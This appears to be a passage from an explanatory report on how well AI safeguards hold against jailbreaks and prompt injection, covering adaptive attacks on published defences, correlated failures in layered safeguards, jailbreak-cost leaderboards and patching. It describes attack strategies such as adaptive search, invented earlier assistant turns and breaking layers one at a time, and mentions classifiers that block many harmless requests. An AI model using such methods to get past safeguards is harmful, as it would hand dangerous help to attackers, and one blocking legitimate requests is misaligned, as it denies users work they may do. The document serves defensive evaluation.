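The case for testing with adaptive attacks comes largely from research on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after small changes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall that other researchers used variants of simple, known attacks to break many defences published at leading conferences. Those defences had looked strong in their original tests because the attacks used there weren't designed to defeat them.

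Computer security has an old rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The rule is usually traced to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers. A defender who follows it tests against an attacker who has read the paper describing the defence.

Testing a defence against an attacker who adapts to it was fairly easy for image models, because programs that needed little computation found working attacks better than any person could. Programs that search for attacks on language models are slower and less reliable, and skilled people still succeed where they fail. Nasr and colleagues say that testing was better in image research ten years ago than it is now for language models, where most researchers either reuse a fixed list of old attacks or run a general-purpose search with a small budget.

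### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had claimed attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

The defences were of four types:

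- Three add text to the prompt. Two of them, the sandwich defence and a similar one called Spotlighting, had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded about 95% of the time or more against both.
- Three train the model on examples of attacks. For one, MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Another, Circuit Breakers, failed every time.
- Four are filters that look for attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded against three of them at least 90% of the time, and against the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.
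- Two rely on a secret, such as a hidden test that the attacker doesn't know about. Against one of these, MELON, attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

Most of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools to carry out office tasks while exposed to planted text meant to divert it. The table gives the AgentDojo results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second column is the share of ordinary tasks the model completed, and the last is the median number of queries before the attack first succeeded, excluding cases where it never did.

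| Defence | Tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Sandwich defence | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
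| MELON (hidden test) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

A fixed attack would have had a 0% success rate against both PIGuard and MELON, which would not have predicted how either performed once the attacker adapted. PIGuard held up best against the adaptive attacks, but it prevented nearly half the ordinary tasks from being completed. The sandwich defence did little against these attacks, although it had been the most effective added text in the long-document tests, where the attacks weren't designed to beat it.

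The choice of model also mattered. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but the adaptive one worked 75% of the time without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have raised these rates, but they didn't test that.

They also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences. Participants beat every challenge. People collectively succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69%, with up to 800 queries per scenario. That comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could try each scenario and the program had one run. The best individual to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%, while two others did worse than the program.

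Most submissions failed. In one scenario protected by MELON, 0.4% of submissions worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode. At that rate, 500 independent tries would have an 87% chance of at least one success, so even a defence that is always broken eventually can block most submissions.

### How far do these results carry over?

None of the 12 tests used a many-shot attack, so they don't show how much adapting would strengthen one. The tests also left out defences that have the model plan all its actions before it reads any outside text. The attacks were bound to fail against these defences in most of the chosen scenarios, though Nasr and colleagues say they suit only some tasks. Three of the four filters tested were small classifiers, much weaker than the ones Anthropic built. The attackers also saw each filter's confidence score, which a real service might hide. The paid testers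 who attacked Anthropic's classifiers could change tactics as they went, so those results come closer to an adaptive test.

Nasr and colleagues point out that in image research, training on a fixed collection of attacks failed against new ones. Training gave real robustness only when it kept generating fresh attacks against the current version of the model, and then only against attacks of that kind. The training in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that flattened the curve for Llama-3.1-8B used a fixed collection, so its near-complete protection may not hold against an attacker who studies the trained model.

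Refusals and warnings at the end of the prompt still need the kind of adaptive test that paraphrasing failed with the word "purple".

Adaptation doesn't always help the attacker much. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compared attacks chosen for their effect on the undefended model with attacks chosen with the defence in mind. The second kind raised the risk remaining after the defence from 0.57 to 0.87 on Gemma 3 and from 0.48 to 0.64 on Gemma 4. On Qwen 3.8, the risk was about 0.04 for both.

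### What can a real attacker afford?

Defenders object that no attacker has unlimited resources. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* gives every attack within a category the same number of queries, because real attackers have to pay for each query and may be caught if they send too many suspicious ones. *Fair ASR* (2026) argues for a shared limit on calls to the model under attack, because many studies keep each method's original settings, which lets some methods search far longer than others.

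The number of calls is a poor measure of the resources a many-shot attack uses. A prompt with 256 demonstrations counts as one call but uses about as many tokens as 32 prompts with 8 demonstrations each. A limit on total tokens would be fairer, although a limit on calls still makes sense if the attacker's main risk is being noticed.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large budgets because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They accept that a defence can be secure in practice if breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, but not if a cluster of processors could break it in a day.

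Their own figures suggest that many of the attacks took few queries even with a guardrail in place. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of queries from 13 to 46. That increase would hardly deter an attacker who can send prompts freely, but it could matter a lot to a company that suspends accounts after 20 suspicious prompts, at least until the attacker opens another account.

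A defence that makes attacks take more effort can still be worth having. Many attackers will copy a published prompt and give up if it fails, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful for stopping them. *TRACE* measures this benefit by dividing the attacker's average effort per request by the success rate, which gives the effort per success. The defence's score is the effort per success with the defence divided by the effort per success without it. Suppose an attacker sends an average of 10 prompts per request to the undefended assistant and succeeds half the time, which comes to 20 prompts per success. With a guardrail, the attacker sends an average of 40 prompts per request and succeeds 10% of the time, which comes to 400 prompts per success, so the guardrail scores 20.

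This score assumes that the attacker starts again with each request. But an attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once, and Anil and colleagues suspected that a many-shot prompt could become one. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore estimates how much an attacker would spend before finding a universal jailbreak. That estimate covers only the first attacker's spending. Anyone who later obtains the prompt can use it for almost nothing until the defender learns to block it.

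## What do layers of defence add when each layer can fail?

A second layer may stop an attack that gets past the first. Suppose a system has three layers and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the three together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if 5% of attacks defeat all three for the same reason, such as a disguise that none of them can detect, about 5% get through, which is fifty times as many.

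More generally, suppose that each of k layers misses a share m of attacks, that a share c defeats every layer for the same reason, and that the remaining failures are independent. The share of attacks that gets through is then

c + (1 − c) × ((m − c) / (1 − c))^k

The table shows the result when m is 10%.

| Layers | No shared cause | 1% of attacks defeat all layers | 5% of attacks defeat all layers |
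|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 5.00% |

If 5% of attacks get past every layer for the same reason, the third and fourth layers add almost nothing, and the defender would gain far more by removing part of that shared cause. These figures hold only if the mix of attacks stays fixed. An attacker who discovers what the 5% have in common can switch entirely to attacks of that kind, and all of them will succeed.

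Honest users, by contrast, benefit when the layers' errors overlap. Three layers that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests will together block about 3% if their errors are independent, but only 1% if they all block the same requests.

A tester can measure how much the layers' failures overlap by running the same attacks through each layer separately. If two layers each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks and their failures are independent, about 10 attacks should get past both. Finding 60 would show that most of the failures have a common cause.

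### Which layers fail together?

In a many-shot attack, the demonstrations could cause several layers to fail together, because those layers may all have to read them. The table sorts the layers by what each one examines.

| Layer | What it goes by | How demonstrations could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training; refusals or warnings in the prompt | The main model's reading of the whole prompt | Directly |
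| Probe | The main model's activations | By shifting those activations |
| Input or exchange classifier | The prompt, or the prompt and reply | Directly, if it is a language model that reads them all at once |
| Output classifier | The reply alone | Only by changing the form of the reply |
| Reasoning monitor | The text in which the model reasons before answering | Only by changing that text |
| Length limit | The number of tokens | Not at all |
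| Account suspension | Earlier flagged prompts | By weakening the classifier that raises the flags |

A refusal at the end of the prompt and a probe both depend on how the main model processes the same text, so either one is better combined with an output classifier than with the other. Even so, if a company trained all its layers on the same examples of harm, they could all fail to recognise a kind of harm that the examples left out.

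*AI Security Leaderboard* recommends reasoning monitors because a model's reasoning may reveal that it is complying even when its final answer is in code. It also recommends that filters consider the conversation history, since an attacker can spread a request over several turns. This has a drawback in a many-shot attack, because the filter's input then includes the demonstrations.

A poor layer adds little protection. In the *LongGuard* tests, four of the six guard models each caught only about one in ten of the longest many-shot prompts. Even if their failures were independent, the four together would miss about two-thirds, whereas Qwen3Guard on its own caught every prompt. A second layer also adds little when the first already works well, as when Ackerman and Panickssery added sanitisation to training that already stopped the insults.

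### Attackers combine methods too

Anil and colleagues found that combining a many-shot attack with some other jailbreaks reduces the number of demonstrations it needs. A defence that only delays the attack is therefore especially vulnerable to such combinations, and each added method that lowers the intercept C shortens the delay further.

In the earlier invented example, doubling C raised that number, n*, from 16 to 64. Suppose a second attack method cuts C by 30%. With an exponent α of 0.5, n* falls from 64 to about 31. Another 30% cut from a further method lowers n* to about 15, which cancels the defence's gain. When the curve is shallow, raising C delays the attack much longer, but lowering C also helps the attacker much more. With α at 0.1, a 30% cut in C divides n* by 35.

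A high enough floor K would still stop the attack, unless the combination also lowers K. No one has published measurements of whether it does.

Combining attack techniques doesn't always help the attacker. A suffix added little to the many-shot attack in long prompts, and *AI Security Leaderboard* found that some techniques made no difference to a combined attack or weakened it. But an attacker can drop whatever doesn't help. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues also found, in *STACK*, that an attacker can defeat the layers of a safeguard system in turn, so a combination doesn't have to beat them all at once.

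### Is there always a prompt that gets through?

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat it. The peer-reviewed journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the result, and NIST then publicised it in June 2026.

The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement. It treats a guardrail as a checker that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of it. The main version also assumes that prompts can be of any length. The policy then blocks infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt produces a longer forbidden one. The proof has four steps:

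1. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement that no computer program of length n or less outputs a particular blocked prompt. Only finitely many programs are that short, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
2. Write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs. It outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
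3. The program has to contain the number n, but writing n in binary takes only about log₂ n digits. For large n, the program is therefore shorter than n.
4. If the program ever produced a prompt, a short program would have output something that the checker had proved no short program could output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

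The checker can't verify a fact about the length of programs, and this concerns prompts that the policy already blocks, so it doesn't follow that a harmful prompt gets past the guardrail. For example, the theorem applies to a guardrail that blocks everything, yet no prompt defeats it. To conclude that a harmful prompt can get through, the argument needs a further premise, such as that the system must keep answering useful prompts and can't always tell them from harmful ones. That premise is plausible, and Vassilev supports it with examples of ambiguous language, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

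Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real context windows, which are finite. In one of its two cases, Vassilev treats the theorem as satisfied when the statement about program length is false, even though the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify. For real systems, the theorem is less convincing than the paper's practical observation that nobody has the resources to test every possible prompt that fits in a modern window.

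Even on the broad reading, the result does not establish how hard the successful prompt is to find. A prompt that would take longer than a lifetime to find is no threat. Vassilev points out that the proof does not show attackers how to find a successful prompt, and he advises making the search take more resources than attackers have. He recommends that companies keep looking for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack works.

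### What does it cost to break a deployed system?

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tried to measure that cost for whole systems, including any safeguards each company runs around its model. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, it collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. One is to invent earlier turns in which the assistant complied. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so FAR.AI picked 1,000 combinations at random and had an experienced tester put together another 500.

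FAR.AI tried each combination on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. It first tested each combination on 8 requests per domain. If the combination succeeded on at least half of them, FAR.AI tested it on 24 different requests in that domain, and if it succeeded on half of those, on the full set of 72. FAR.AI called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in any domain. The table gives the results from July 2026.

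| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the tester | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

On the weaker models, the experienced tester's combinations were much more likely than random ones to be universal jailbreaks. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the tester's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and about 2%.

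FAR.AI calculated the $58 average by dividing its spending by the number of jailbreaks it found. Multiplying back gives a total of about $3,700 for the random search on Grok 4.5. By a separate estimate, an attacker who stops at the first success and must confirm that it is reliable would spend $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain and excluding biology. In the cyberattack domain on Grok 4.5, the two methods give $24 and $206, so the exact figures mean less than the ranking, which stayed the same when FAR.AI varied its assumptions.

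The $14,000 is a statistical bound, not a sum that anyone spent. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share that would work is probably no higher than about 3 in 1,000. FAR.AI converted a limit of this kind into dollars. The formula includes each model's own price per query, yet the same figure appears for biological requests on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the random search also found nothing. The figure therefore can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

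Safeguards can also differ within one company. FAR.AI's tester found 10 biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on the next version, Grok 4.5, while the other four domains stayed about as weak or got weaker. FAR.AI's public summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is misleading here because it describes a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain tested.

### Why a clean result is only a minimum

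FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard that identifies easily broken systems, so a system that passes may still be vulnerable. This is mainly because the test used only static attacks, which don't change in response to the target's replies. It left out automated searches that adjust after each refusal, because running them on so many combinations would have required too many resources. Nasr and colleagues used such searches to break defences with near-perfect scores.

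The automated judges were also strict. In a check against 600 hand-labelled replies, they missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes. If those error rates applied evenly, an attack that truly worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% mark. Strong jailbreaks may be easier to judge than average ones, so the actual undercount could be smaller. A malicious user may also need the answer to only one request, and so would not need a universal jailbreak.

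The test doesn't show how the two stronger systems would respond to a long many-shot attack. FAR.AI sent each attack as a single user message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, so any invented turns were presumably inside that message. FAR.AI also doesn't report results by number of demonstrations.

FAR.AI attributes the better results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. That is plausible, but the testers saw each system from outside, so they can't tell which layer stopped which attack, or whether the models would have refused on their own. Switching off one layer at a time would show this, but only the companies can do it.

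Other evidence suggests that layers usually delay a successful attack. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that testers broke every system they tried, but that the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. More capable models were not much harder to break, as capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the gains to engineering work on safeguards.

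In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that covers newer models, and it funds the evaluations itself. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, hidden instructions in outside text compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, the lowest rate of any model. The highest was 94.3%, for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks. Google's good result doesn't contradict the poor one FAR.AI reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the model and the kind of attack were different.

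Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones in Gray Swan's tests. Whoever runs an open model supplies its outside layers, so a malicious user running one can leave them out. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, as expected, since each attempt gives the attacker another chance to succeed.

### Attackers can choose the weakest system

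Layers within one system work together because an attack has to get past all of them. Safeguards at different companies don't combine this way, because someone whom Claude Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5. If both models could give the same dangerous help, an attacker only has to break whichever is easier.

Strong safeguards therefore matter most for abilities that weaker systems lack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has built this idea into a draft scheme for rating jailbreaks, which it published in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

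- Capability gain measures how much the jailbreak offers an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Capability scope measures how many kinds of task it works on.
- Ease of deployment measures how little skill and effort it takes to use.
- Ease of discovery measures how easily an attacker can find it.

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most, and it is measured against available technology, so a jailbreak that scores 3 today could score 0 once freely available tools can do the same work. A score of 0 means companies should deal with the problem in the ordinary way, though it may still be harmful.

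By these criteria, the attack that makes a polite assistant rude would score 0 for capability gain, since anyone can write an insult without a model. A many-shot attack that unlocked serious hacking skills could score high. Many-shot jailbreaking in general would be easy to discover, because it has been public since 2024 and *Explained*, Kumari's newspaper guide to jailbreaks, lists it among the known methods. But the framework rates particular jailbreaks, and one that works on a well-defended model may be much harder to find than the general technique.

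The draft covers only cyberattacks. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the scheme in the meantime. The scheme closely resembles an earlier draft by Anthropic, which includes an extra reason to raise a jailbreak's rating if the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. The many-shot attack fits that description well if it relies on the same mechanism as useful in-context learning.

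### Layers that don't depend on reading the text

A limit on prompt length doesn't depend on interpreting the prompt, so it fails for different reasons from the model and its classifiers. But it is hard to set the limit low enough. Anil and colleagues fitted 256 demonstrations into nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 270 tokens each. With 8 demonstrations, only about 1% of deception requests succeeded against Claude 2.0. Keeping an attacker to 8 would require a limit of roughly 2,200 tokens, about half the length of a long essay, which is too short for customers who pay to have contracts or software analysed. The limit would still allow 8 demonstrations of insults, enough to make most of Claude 2.0's replies rude.

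A company could instead reject invented assistant turns, but this has the same drawbacks as deleting them. Developers lose their sample replies, and an attacker can put the invented conversation in a single user message. A less strict policy would allow long prompts and invented turns only on accounts with a good record, but new customers with honest purposes would then have to wait or prove who they are.

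Account monitoring works against repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, a classifier flags every failure, and the company closes an account after 20 flags, the attacker has about a 10% chance of success per account and needs about ten accounts on average. FAR.AI's dollar figures include only the price of queries, so a real search would cost more than those figures if the company closed accounts quickly.

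Under this rule, some honest users could lose their accounts. The chemical-weapons classifier described earlier wrongly flagged 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions. At that rate, a chemistry student would collect 20 flags after about 77 questions. The company could have a person review each case before closing the account, but that takes staff and requires employees to read customers' conversations.

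A security tester and a criminal may both ask for help breaking into a network, and Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. It intends to block such requests on Claude Fable 5 until it can better restrict access to people it trusts. It also set the cybersecurity classifiers to block more probably harmless requests than on earlier models, including a large fraction of low-risk ones. FAR.AI's 360 test requests were all harmful, so Claude Fable 5's leaderboard score reflects the benefit of this caution but not the harmless requests it blocks.

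### Patching and limiting the damage

Rapid patching shortens the time a jailbreak stays useful. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Anthropic had already opened a programme for researchers to submit possible jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, but it covers only cybersecurity.

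A patch may cover only the exact prompt that someone reported. FAR.AI expected companies to have blocked public jailbreaks, so it adapted them instead of copying them. The underlying methods often still worked on the weaker models. Blocking one many-shot prompt would achieve even less, since the attacker can replace every demonstration with another that teaches the same behaviour. A useful patch has to target the pattern the prompts share, for instance by checking each demonstration separately.

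False blocks also add up as patches accumulate. If each patch wrongly blocks 0.01% of harmless requests, a hundred independent patches block about 1%. The company therefore has to retest old patches on ordinary traffic and remove those that no longer stop enough attacks to justify the harmless requests they block.

When a model can act as well as talk, a company can also limit what a successful attack achieves. Kumari describes Microsoft's advice to assume that someone could manipulate the model, restrict the data and tools it can reach, and require a person's approval for sensitive actions. An assistant without access to customer records can't reveal them, however many demonstrations it reads. The restrictions don't stop harmful text, though, and they make the assistant less useful. Approval also slows legitimate work, and an employee who approves hundreds of routine actions a day may stop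 checking them carefully.
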